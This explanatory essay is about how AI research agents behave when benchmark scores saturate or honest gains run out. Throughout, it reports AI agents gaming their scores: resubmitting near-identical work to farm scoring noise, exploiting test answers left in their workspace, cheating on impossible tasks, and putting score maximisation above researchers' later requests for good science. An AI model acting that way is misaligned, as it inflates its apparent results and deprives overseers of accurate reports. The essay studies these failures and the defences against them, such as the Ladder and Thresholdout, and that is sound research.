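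The experiment would be expensive but feasible. If 90% of saturated runs and 40% of the others led to harder tests, about 13 runs of each kind would detect the difference four times out of five. At 16 hours each, the runs would take a little over 400 hours in total, and they could run in parallel. Arcadia's researchers plan to measure how a run's success depends on the time people spend defining the task and the metric. This related measurement would be useful, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of headroom, because people who take more time may also choose better tasks.

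### When an agent writes its own metric

An agent that writes its own metric partly chooses its own goal. Suppose the small language model from the mathematics example gets all 1,000 questions right and the agent decides to write a harder test. The new test could use longer sums, word problems or proofs, and training for each would produce a different model. The developer asked only for a higher score and never chose which kind of test to use.

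In Arcadia's saturated run, the task limited the agents' choice of harder tests, because any such test had to involve surviving fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can vary in data, length and intensity, and a method that survives one version may fail another, so the agents' choice of tests still affected which method came out best.

An agent's own tests are also likely to make its work look better than it is, even if the agent doesn't try to cheat. If it writes ten harder tests and continues with only the three where it makes progress, its results will look better than they would on someone else's test. The agent can also see every item, so the new test isn't held out. Someone else has to check the result on a test the agent didn't write. They also have to understand what the agent's tests measured, which is difficult when the reports are as cryptic as Arcadia's became.

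### Loops that keep only improvements

Arcadia's agents could change direction because their scaffold accepted any finding. Agents have much less freedom in a simple hill-climbing loop, where a program keeps only the changes that raise the score. Once the score is at 100%, the program rejects every change, so the output stays the same however long the loop runs. The only harm is the wasted computing.

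In the blog post *When Your Benchmark Scores 100%*, Bob (2026), an AI agent that runs on software called gptme, describes a loop that proposed improvements to gptme and tried them on a suite of 16 tests, with tasks such as analysing data files. The score started near zero and reached full marks in March 2026. The loop then ran for 11 days without keeping any changes. In 31 of the latest 35 attempts, the changed version also got full marks, so the loop rejected it for not improving the score. It also undid the other four changes.

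The fault went unnoticed for so long because the status reports counted attempts rather than accepted changes, so they showed an active service and healthy experiments. Bob (2026) reports in *When Self-Improvement Saturates* that the problem came to light in the logs, which showed 20 attempts that day and none accepted. Bob then switched the loop to a harder suite with 19 checks and kept the old suite to catch changes that break something.

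Both posts are informal, and their numbers are hard to reconcile. One gives a rate of 15 attempts a day, or about 165 in 11 days, while the other gives a total of 35. The main event is still believable, because a strict rule would produce it at a full score.

To prevent a repeat, Bob proposes a short check on the last ten attempts. It reports saturation if all ten got full marks and the loop kept none of them. It also gives a vaguer warning if the loop rejected more than 90% of them, which with ten attempts means all ten. That warning would often be a false alarm, because even if one proposed change in ten is a real improvement, a healthy loop will reject ten in a row about 35% of the time. But it is still useful, because faulty test items can hold the attainable maximum below 100%, and then a loop can be stuck without ever getting full marks.

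With a strict rule and a score that doesn't vary by chance, the program could stop as soon as a version gets full marks instead of waiting for ten attempts, because the loop can't accept any later version. If the full score might have been luck, it makes sense to wait or, better still, to test the current version again. For example, a version with a 95% chance of passing each of 16 tests gets full marks 44% of the time. If the program records that lucky score and doesn't repeat the test, it will reject every later version, even one with a 99% chance of passing each test.

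A loop can also use a looser rule and keep any change that doesn't lower the score. Below the maximum, this helps when an improvement needs two changes and the first doesn't raise the score by itself. A strict rule discards that first change, while the looser rule keeps it and may reach the improvement.

At the maximum, however, the looser rule lets faults build up in the software, because the loop keeps every change that passes the tests. If each accepted change has a 5% chance of breaking something that no test covers, the chance of at least one such fault after 35 changes is 83%, while the score stays at 100%. Chance variation in the test results adds to the problem, because the version with a 95% chance of passing each test will replace a better one nearly half the time.

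A developer can reduce the drift by adding a tie-breaker, such as shorter code. The loop then keeps the shorter of two versions with full marks. This gives the loop headroom again, but it may delete code that handles rare cases, because no test covers them. Like the agent that writes its own test, the developer has chosen a new goal and needs to check that it is a good one.

### Why a finite goal need not make an agent stop

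Bob's loop would have stopped if its code had contained a rule for stopping. Some agents that choose their own actions finish early once they get full marks on a visible test, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that giving an agent a finite goal is not enough to ensure that it stops.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. After making 32 paperclips, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and that they all meet the specification. Another test would make success slightly more probable. Unless the test has some drawback, or the agent has something better to do, testing again has a higher expected utility than stopping.

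Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each round of testing and repair removes 90% of the remaining doubt. The first round raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points and the second by 0.09. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the agent always has a reason to do another round. Now suppose each round also carries a penalty equivalent to a one-in-a-million drop in the probability of success. The agent will stop after four rounds, because the gain from a fifth would be smaller than the penalty. The goal is finite in both cases, but only the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop.

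How Bostrom's argument applies to an agent with a saturated metric depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is full marks on the leaderboard, the agent can see that it has them and has little left to check. If the goal is whatever the metric was supposed to measure, a full score leaves plenty of doubt, which the agent can reduce by running harder tests. Arcadia's agents may have been doing something like this, which would be a useful version of the endless testing Bostrom describes, with a time limit of 16 hours. But his argument is about ideal agents, and language models may not choose their actions this way.

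An alternative is to use a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and doesn't need to keep counting them.

Armstrong objects that a satisficer that can change its own code may turn itself into a maximiser. An agent that maximises a given utility will, on average, do at least as well by that measure as one that satisfices, so if the satisficer has not yet reached its target, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to get there.

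A reader of the post illustrated this with a game show. The contestant is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. It gets eight paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine because that meets its target, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, so its expected total is nine. The contestant can therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

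Other readers objected that this depends on how the satisficer works. A satisficer that chooses its whole strategy in advance can plan to refuse the nine paperclips without rewriting itself. If the limit is part of the utility function, so that ten paperclips are worth no more than nine, the contestant gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that an agent with such a limit is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. That leaves it open to Bostrom's problem of endless testing.

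Another weakness of a threshold for expected utility is that it allows wild gambles. A 1% chance of 900 paperclips is worth nine on average, so a satisficer with a target of nine may accept it and will most likely end up with none. Similarly, an agent that needs an expected score of 95% has no reason to prefer a safe method to a risky one with the same average. A developer who wants a reliable result should ask for a high probability of reaching 95%.

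Current agents can rarely rewrite themselves during a task, but they can start other programs. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer may reach its target by building a helper that maximises, and that the helper may keep running after the target is met. Bob's loop was a harmless example of a program with no instruction to stop.

### Targets that language models must not exceed

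In experiments, language models have failed to stop even when continuing lowered their score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could hold a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. They ran each test ten times per model, with 100 steps each time.

At every step, the model chose how much to consume. Consumption raised a level, and random changes lowered it by about one unit per step on average. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed. When the level was more than ten units above or below the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of that distance. It was shown the points earned and lost as separate figures, along with the full history of the run.

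With one target, both models largely succeeded, and they waited when the level was too high. With two independent targets, they repeatedly held one level steady and drove the other far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption for the second level by five units at almost every step, eventually reaching 325 units at a time. The level ended 10,978 units above a target of 100. At the second-to-last step, the model gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

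For an ideal agent, two targets should be not much harder than one. Armstrong noted in the discussion of his post that a satisficer with two thresholds can treat them as one by tracking whichever has the smaller surplus. The models in *BioBlue* could have done much the same by always attending to the level further from its target.

Another test had no upper limits but gave diminishing returns. At each step, the model divided up to ten units between two running totals, and the larger a total was, the less an extra unit added to the reward. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same total from step 11 onwards, and finished with 1,076 in that total and 154 in the other. By the paper's formula, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the smaller total. The model also lost 460 points at that step because the totals were so uneven. Adding a sentence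 about the benefits of balance to the instructions improved the results, but the model still sometimes favoured one total in this way.

The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong, so they seem to have understood the tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, one of which is that the models may tend to continue the pattern of their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions. The run in which consumption kept rising by five units fits this explanation well, because a system trained to predict text would tend to continue such a sequence. A test with a renewable stock of food also fits it. GPT-4o mini began to harvest two, three and four units in turn at step 34 and was still repeating that pattern at the end.

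The experiments don't show how common these failures are, even in the two models tested. The researchers looked for failures by hand and reported no overall rates, and in some runs the models did well throughout. The set-up also encouraged excess to some extent, since consumption earned points and the models were told to "optimise for the best rewards". These incentives can't fully explain a run in which the penalty was more than 300 times the gain, but a version with no points for consumption would be a cleaner test.

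More recent agents seem better at keeping to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they managed a hedge fund in a simulated stock market with instructions to maximise profit, and they mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to pursue another. But when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

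Profit has no maximum, so that study doesn't test whether agents stop when they reach one. It does suggest a risk for groups like Arcadia's, where agents read one another's work. If one agent replaces a saturated metric with a badly chosen one, the others may adopt the new goal from the shared record without examining it.

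## Why do agents resubmit near-identical work when real gains run out?

If a score varies by chance, an agent with no good ideas left can still raise it by resubmitting the same work, or a trivial variation, until it gets a lucky result. Arcadia's researchers call this lottery-farming, though noise farming is a plainer name. It was pointless in Arcadia's saturated run but worked well in the other two, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

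### The best of many equal submissions

Suppose an AI judge gives an essay 70 points out of 100 on average, with a random error whose standard deviation, s, is 3 points. If an agent submits the essay k times and keeps the best score, that score will exceed 70 by roughly

s × √(2 ln k)

on average, provided that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The formula is accurate only for enormous values of k. For the numbers of submissions in a real run it is too high, so the table also gives the exact averages.

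| Submissions of the same essay | Average gain of the best score (points) | Gain by the formula (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 150 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 11.2 |

After 150 submissions, the leaderboard shows about 78 for an essay that is still worth 70. Another 150 would add only 0.7 points, but they would take the agent almost no effort.

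This can look like progress on a chart. Submission number k has a one-in-k chance of setting a new record, so 150 identical submissions set between five and six records on average, counting the first. The records come quickly at first and then more slowly, much like in honest research.

A lucky record also makes honest work less rewarding. Suppose an hour of research would raise the essay's true value from 70 to 72. The improved essay would beat a record of 78 only with a lucky error of more than six points, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the agent instead spends the hour resubmitting the old essay 60 times, it has about a 20% chance of setting a new record.

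An error of 3 points is realistic. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) scored the same agents repeatedly on four benchmarks and found standard deviations of 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points. They were studying systems that write new instructions for an agent, test them and keep those that score higher.

Such a system can select for luck even when every candidate is an honest attempt at improvement. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances are then 1 and 9, so only a tenth of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. The best-scoring of 150 candidates would score 8.4 points above average, but its true quality would be only 0.8 points above average.

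Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 sets of instructions for command-line tasks. The estimated success rate rose from 49.2% for a single random candidate to 61.8% for the best of 100. Most of that rise would have appeared even if all the candidates had been equally good, and real differences between them added only about three points. When the researchers compared two candidates by running each once, the one that scored higher was the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

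Noise farming fails when a deterministic scorer receives exactly the same output, because the score stays the same. An agent can get round this by changing something unimportant. In the mathematics example, it could retrain the small model with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The new model will answer a slightly different set of questions correctly, and some seeds will score higher by chance on the test's 1,000 questions.

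This kind of luck is harder to detect than a judge's generosity. If the judge grades the winning essay again, the score will probably fall back towards 70, but the lucky small model will get the same high score every time it takes the same test. Only new questions will show that it is no better at mathematics.

### Noise farming in Arcadia's runs

In one of Arcadia's runs, agents had to teach a language model bundles of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle. Given part of a bundle, the model had to supply the rest. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, as long as its answers stayed coherent. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge missed that some agents had gamed the metric.

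The check-ins with copies of the agents revealed three cases of misbehaviour. One agent had abandoned its own approach to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public metric was uninformative and was optimising directly for the held-out scores. A third called the held-out metric "noise-dominated" and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. With ten equivalent submissions, noise alone raises the best score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Arcadia's researchers say these episodes didn't spoil the run overall, but they worry that such subtle cheating is the most important kind to catch.

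Noise farming took over the other run completely. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post, judged by language models, arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions through their conversations with it. Arcadia's researchers hoped that the agents would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions only some wording and the order of sentences had changed. The agents had quickly worked out how the judges scored posts and concluded that the scoring was noisy. All of them ended up resubmitting the same post in a loop.

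When the researchers intervened to ask for good science, the agents gave priority to the original instruction to maximise the score. The two instructions conflicted and the leaderboard kept reinforcing the older one, so this was not plain disobedience. A rerun with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions had similar results. The task may have encouraged this behaviour, because it fixed the conclusion in advance. Arcadia's researchers suggest that the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

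One agent in the rerun did return to research for a while, after restarting with a fresh context that no longer held the record of its earlier work. It stopped resubmitting rivals' posts and began to collect and analyse data from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models tend to continue their own recent patterns, which could explain why a fresh context helped. The relapse is harder to explain this way, because the agent's most recent actions had been real research. Losing first place seems to have been enough by itself to cause the relapse, although this is a single case.

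### Other reasons for near-identical submissions

A reader of Arcadia's post described a similar case from a personal project. The reader had asked Claude to write a program that redraws images as polygons, and gave it scores on a hidden validation set. The instructions warned against overfitting (fitting the quirks of particular data) and said the true goal was to do well on a separate test set, whose scores Claude would never see. Claude still used the same algorithm for the last 13 of its 20 submissions, changing only the random seed.

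This was a poor way to pursue the stated goal, but the instructions also required at least 20 submissions. An agent that ran out of ideas after seven still had to send 13 more. Trying new seeds may also have helped a little on the hidden test, if some seeds produced a genuinely better program.

Agents can also get stuck on one idea without trying to exploit luck. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight runs that began from the same state with the same model and task. Their best scores levelled off for long stretches and finished between 68.3 and 100.0. Later submissions in each run were mostly similar to earlier ones. The runs that stalled at low scores had not exhausted the real gains, because other runs found much better solutions. An agent making small changes to a mediocre idea may look much like one resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score. The agent's reasoning can help to tell the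 two apart, as it did when Arcadia's agent called the metric noise-dominated.

How often agents do this varies a lot between models. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) gave agents 29 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours and unlimited submissions for each. A language model classified 200 rounds of work per model. GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its rounds, compared with 7.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Adjusting settings is often legitimate, so these figures are at best an upper limit on noise farming. Bespoke Labs also notes that the Claude models sometimes tried several variants privately before submitting one. Models that submitted more tended to do worse on the hidden tests, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

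### How much research agents overfit

A research agent usually submits the candidate with the best validation score, which is measured on data reserved for comparing candidates. The more candidates it compares, the more the winner's score depends on luck. Several studies from 2026 measured how much harm this does.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 past Kaggle machine-learning competitions and measured their percentile rank among the human entries. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. In the main version, the system scored every candidate on the same hidden data and used a second hidden set to make the final choice. The average rank in that version rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72.

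Choosing the final submission by the hidden data that guided the agents' search kept working, and choosing by the second hidden set was hardly better. If the agents had been overfitting the first set, choosing by it should have worked increasingly badly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky data splits and other noise caused what earlier researchers took for memorisation. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new procedure also stopped agents from reporting inflated scores from faulty evaluation code.

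*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared the submission with the best validation score to the one that did best on the hidden test. When an agent made many independent attempts, the submission with the best validation score did 6.8 percentile points worse on the hidden test. When the agent worked in one continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points, perhaps because the agent used the same validation procedure throughout. These gaps somewhat overstate the avoidable loss, since the submission that does best on the hidden test does so partly by luck.

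Validation scores are still informative. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), they identified the better solution 72.2% of the time. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared winning programs with fresh implementations of the same ideas on 31 classification tasks. The winning programs did better by only 0.38 and 0.45 points under two ways of writing the code. That gap is small for most purposes, but when scores are close to the maximum, it could exceed the real difference between two methods.

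### The Ladder mechanism

An agent can exploit luck on a fixed test only if it sees which submissions were lucky. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reveals much less. It reports a new best score only if a submission beats the old one by at least a set step, η, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If the step is one point and the reported best is 91, the leaderboard still reports 91 for a submission that scores 91.6, but reports 92 for one that scores 92.3.

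With a one-point step, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the agent makes. This limits how many different sequences of answers the agent could ever receive, and so how closely it can fit its work to the test. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on a test of n items, a suitable step will very probably keep the reported best score within an error of order

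(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the best true score among the submissions. This holds for any strategy the agent uses. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so even a huge number does limited damage.

An ordinary leaderboard with precise scores is much more vulnerable, because an agent can combine its lucky submissions. On a test with yes-or-no answers, it can submit random guesses, keep those that score above 50% and answer each question by majority vote among them. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the luckiest submission would score about 2.6 points above chance, but the vote would score about 11 points above chance. The vote would still do no better than chance on new questions. When Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

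That simulation used a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the step to about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When the researchers applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the top ten hardly changed. This suggests that its side effects are small, but the contest had little overfitting to prevent.

The proven guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 150 submissions, the full formula guarantees accuracy only to within about 33 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. A developer can get a stronger guarantee by revealing even less and limiting the number of improvements.

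Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this with Claude research agents on eight datasets. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten the previous best. These agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. On the classification tasks, where the tests had at least 5,000 items, the guaranteed margins were about 0.6 to 2.5 points with at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. By the paper's basic formula, limiting improvements to seven would reduce the margin in the 1,000-question example from 33 points to 12.

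The agents that saw full scores didn't noticeably overfit either, so the experiment shows that the restriction does little harm, but not that it was needed. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score whatever it took.

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that the test items are independent draws from the population of interest and that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Six agents that share their results, as Arcadia's do, would therefore need about six times as many items as one agent would if each had its own Ladder. A single Ladder for the whole group avoids this increase.

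### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects only the best score. A researcher may also want to know how well other submissions did, or whether one feature of the data predicts the answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues devised a method called Thresholdout for answering many such questions with the same held-out data (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015).

Suppose the developer gives the agent 1,000 practice questions and keeps another 1,000 hidden. For each submitted model, Thresholdout works as follows:

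1. It calculates the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it reports the practice score.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold also includes random noise, so the agent can't find its exact value by trial and error. As long as the practice and hidden scores are close, the agent sees only the practice score and learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. A seed that happens to suit the hidden questions therefore earns no reward. If the agent overfits the practice questions instead, the gap between the two scores soon exceeds the threshold.

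Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a large enough hidden set, all answers will very probably be within a chosen margin τ of the truth until the budget B runs out. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, with 1/τ² and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of B. The agent can therefore make very many queries if few of them reveal overfitting.

In a demonstration, the researchers generated 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method could be expected to predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They selected the features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set, because the researchers had already used that set to choose the features. When they repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, the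 reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

The demonstration used looser settings than the proof requires. The proof's constants would require nearly six million hidden examples for 150 queries, a margin of five points and a budget of one. The method also assumes that the hidden examples are independent draws from the relevant population, that each query is an average over individual examples, and that the agent has no other access to the hidden set.

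### When the judge itself is noisy

Neither method would have fixed Arcadia's blog-post run. Both methods guard against luck in the choice of test items, but Arcadia's judges could give the same post different scores. With the essay judge from earlier and a Ladder step of 3 points, 150 resubmissions would still make the reported best at least about 5 points too high, because it is always within one step of the highest score received.

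Averaging ten gradings of every submission would reduce the standard deviation from 3 points to 0.95, and the gain from 150 resubmissions would fall from 7.9 points to 2.5. Grading the winner again and counting only the new scores removes the bias completely. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that does this for control problems in spaceflight. The system measures how much results vary between random seeds, then reruns the best result with new seeds and reports the new average. It credits an improvement only if it clearly exceeds the measured noise. The check works only if the agent can't repeat it until it passes, because repeated checks would let the agent select a lucky score again.

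A developer can also limit submissions. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had agents design watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated text. They told the first agent that it had four submissions and each later agent that it had only one, and found that this produced more creative designs and less adjustment of settings. Although an agent with one submission can't pick the luckiest of several, the developer can still do so across agents. Gloaguen and colleagues collected 52 designs this way, so some of the best scores probably involved luck, and they tested two selected designs again on new data.

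## When do agents turn to exploiting the scorer?

Scorer exploitation requires a flaw in the scoring that lets an agent raise its score without doing the task better, whereas noise farming requires only that scores vary by chance. Several experiments suggest that agents exploit scorers more often when honest success gets harder. But some do it while honest progress is still easy, and the rate also depends on the pressure to improve, the agent's ability and how easy the scorer is to exploit.

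### Harder tasks with the same shortcut

The most direct evidence comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted shortcuts in text versions of games and used software to record every use of one. Five models each played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle ten times at each of five difficulty levels, with the same kinds of shortcut available at every level. For most models and games, shortcut use rose steadily with difficulty.

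A harder game can also last longer, which gives the agent more time to find a shortcut. Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes more moves with more disks. This is less of a worry with Wordle, because its harder versions allow fewer guesses.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made a similar comparison on tasks that agents solve with tools. The standard and hard versions offer the same shortcuts, but successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. None of the 13 models took the shortcuts less often on the hard version, and the overall increase was statistically significant. The change was small for models that rarely exploited anything, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0% to 1.8%. That increase, taken alone, could be chance.

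Agents may turn to exploits partly because these attempts take fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than honest work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. The same shortcut can also become more attractive as the task gets harder. Suppose a shortcut uses a fifth as many tokens as honest work. If honest work succeeds half the time, the shortcut gives a better return per token when its chance of success exceeds 10%. If honest work on a harder task succeeds only 20% of the time, that threshold falls to 4%. However, models may not reason this way, and no exploit in *SWE-Marathon* earned any reward.

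### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took this to the extreme in *ImpossibleBench*, with programming tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests in two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of shorter programming problems). In one version, one test expects a result that contradicts the task description, and in the other, a new test contradicts an existing one. They instruct the agent to follow the description and to stop if the tests are wrong. The highest honest score is therefore 0%, and every pass counts as cheating.

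On the SWE-bench tasks with two conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The average over all eight models was 38%. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when only one test had changed. Perhaps a single odd test looks more like a real requirement than two contradictory tests do.

Agents don't always cheat when a task has no honest solution, though. GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered test. These tasks were also impossible to solve honestly, but they involved a single file and the model had no tools. The SWE-bench tasks involved whole software projects and a fuller set of tools, which may have given the agent more opportunities to cheat.

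Repeated failure seems to make agents slightly more likely to cheat. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating didn't depend on repeated failed submissions. However, an agent that can read the tests may notice the contradiction before it submits anything.

Many of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face believed their tasks were impossible and prioritised satisfying the scorer over solving them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an evaluation organisation, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

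### Pressure to keep improving

People who work with coding agents often look only at a score and keep asking for a better one. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the agent. In their experiments, the agent tries to improve a machine-learning program that is scored on a public test, and the test's answers are in the agent's workspace. A hidden test shows whether the program has really improved.

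In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted a prediction task based on census records five times. Each run lasted up to ten rounds, and after every round a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one. The agents exploited the public test in all ten runs. The public score reached 100% every time, while average hidden accuracy stayed near 81%.

GPT-5.4 first exploited the test in round 1.4 on average, so in at least three of its five runs it did so in the first round, before it had seen a score, a target or a request for an improvement. The user's later messages set a target of 95%, which may have been impossible to reach honestly, but that can't explain the earliest exploits. The agent's initial instructions did mention that the file contained the answers, and didn't forbid using them.

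The main experiment, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions, covering tables, text and images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) were exploitative, and every task had at least one. The paper's conclusion gives a total of 462, but its rates for each model family fit 403. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the rounds they checked. Most of its errors were missed exploits, so the true number is probably higher.

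Exploitation often ended real improvement, because the software stopped a run once its public score was perfect. This ended 93% of the exploitative runs by OpenAI's GPT models and 67% of those by Claude models. On a task to locate handwritten Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 finished one run with a public score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 0.00. Unlike Arcadia's agents, which had hours left after reaching full marks, these agents had no chance to build harder tests.

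The researchers tested the effect of pressure by varying the tone of the user's messages on three tasks. Four agents each ran every task once at each level of pressure.

| Pressure | Typical message | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
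| Very high | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

Exploitation began much earlier under high pressure than under low pressure. If pressure made no difference, a gap as large as 3 against 9 runs would arise about 4% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The trend also partly reversed at the highest pressure level.

Roth and colleagues found that pressure had hardly any effect in their games. They told models that they would be punished for losing, or even that their existence depended on winning, and Claude and Gemini used the shortcuts slightly less often. This result may differ from AgentPressureBench's because Roth and colleagues put the pressure in the instructions for a single game, whereas the users in AgentPressureBench applied it after every round.

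The agents in AgentPressureBench also couldn't choose to stop. An agent that had run out of honest ideas still had to respond to every request until round 30, unless its public score became perfect first. Even in the low-pressure condition, agents were asked to improve further, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if nobody asked for more.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In AgentPressureBench, agents that did better on the hidden tests also exploited the public ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30. But these correlations come from only 13 agents in four families. The GPT models exploited the public tests in 61% of their runs, the Claude models in 27%, and the DeepSeek and Llama models in about 4%. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how different companies train their models.

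*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Agents wrote whole programs, such as databases and compilers. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all models got close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

The two studies measure different things. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps arose because the parts of a program didn't fit together, which is a failure of skill. For example, they tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using the study's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid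 programs, which its original tests had never checked. A weaker model is more likely to leave gaps like this, while a stronger one may be better at finding a flaw in the scorer.

The same model can also behave very differently from one setting to another, so its rate of exploitation on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In the games of Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of shortcut use among 12 models, at 8.5%, but it exploited the scorer in 97.1% of its runs in AgentPressureBench.

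### Easy opportunities

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for undeserved scores in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of runs with such a score ranged from zero in five groups to 67.0% on a set of science tasks, where the audit covered only successful runs. On that set, two models from different companies had similar rates, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6, which suggests that the benchmark mattered more than the model.

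The researchers conclude that such failures depend on the shortcut a benchmark makes available, not on the subject or difficulty of the task alone. The shortcut clearly matters, but the audit didn't vary difficulty while keeping the shortcut fixed, so it can't show how much difficulty adds. On a subset of the science tasks, runs that relied on the shortcut averaged 0.85 and the others averaged 0.40. Those tasks were evidently hard to solve honestly, so the easy shortcut and the difficulty may both have contributed to the failures.

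For five of the benchmarks, the researchers audited runs that already looked suspicious, so the rates for those benchmarks don't show how common undeserved scores are. Some of the undeserved scores involved no exploitation by the agent, because a faulty scorer gave credit for bad work.

### Longer runs

If agents exploit the scorer when honest gains run out, the gap between measured and real improvement should grow as a run gets longer. An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix to *SpecBench* found this pattern when three models each had 100 steps to improve programs from two benchmarks, Kernel-Bench and ALE-Bench.

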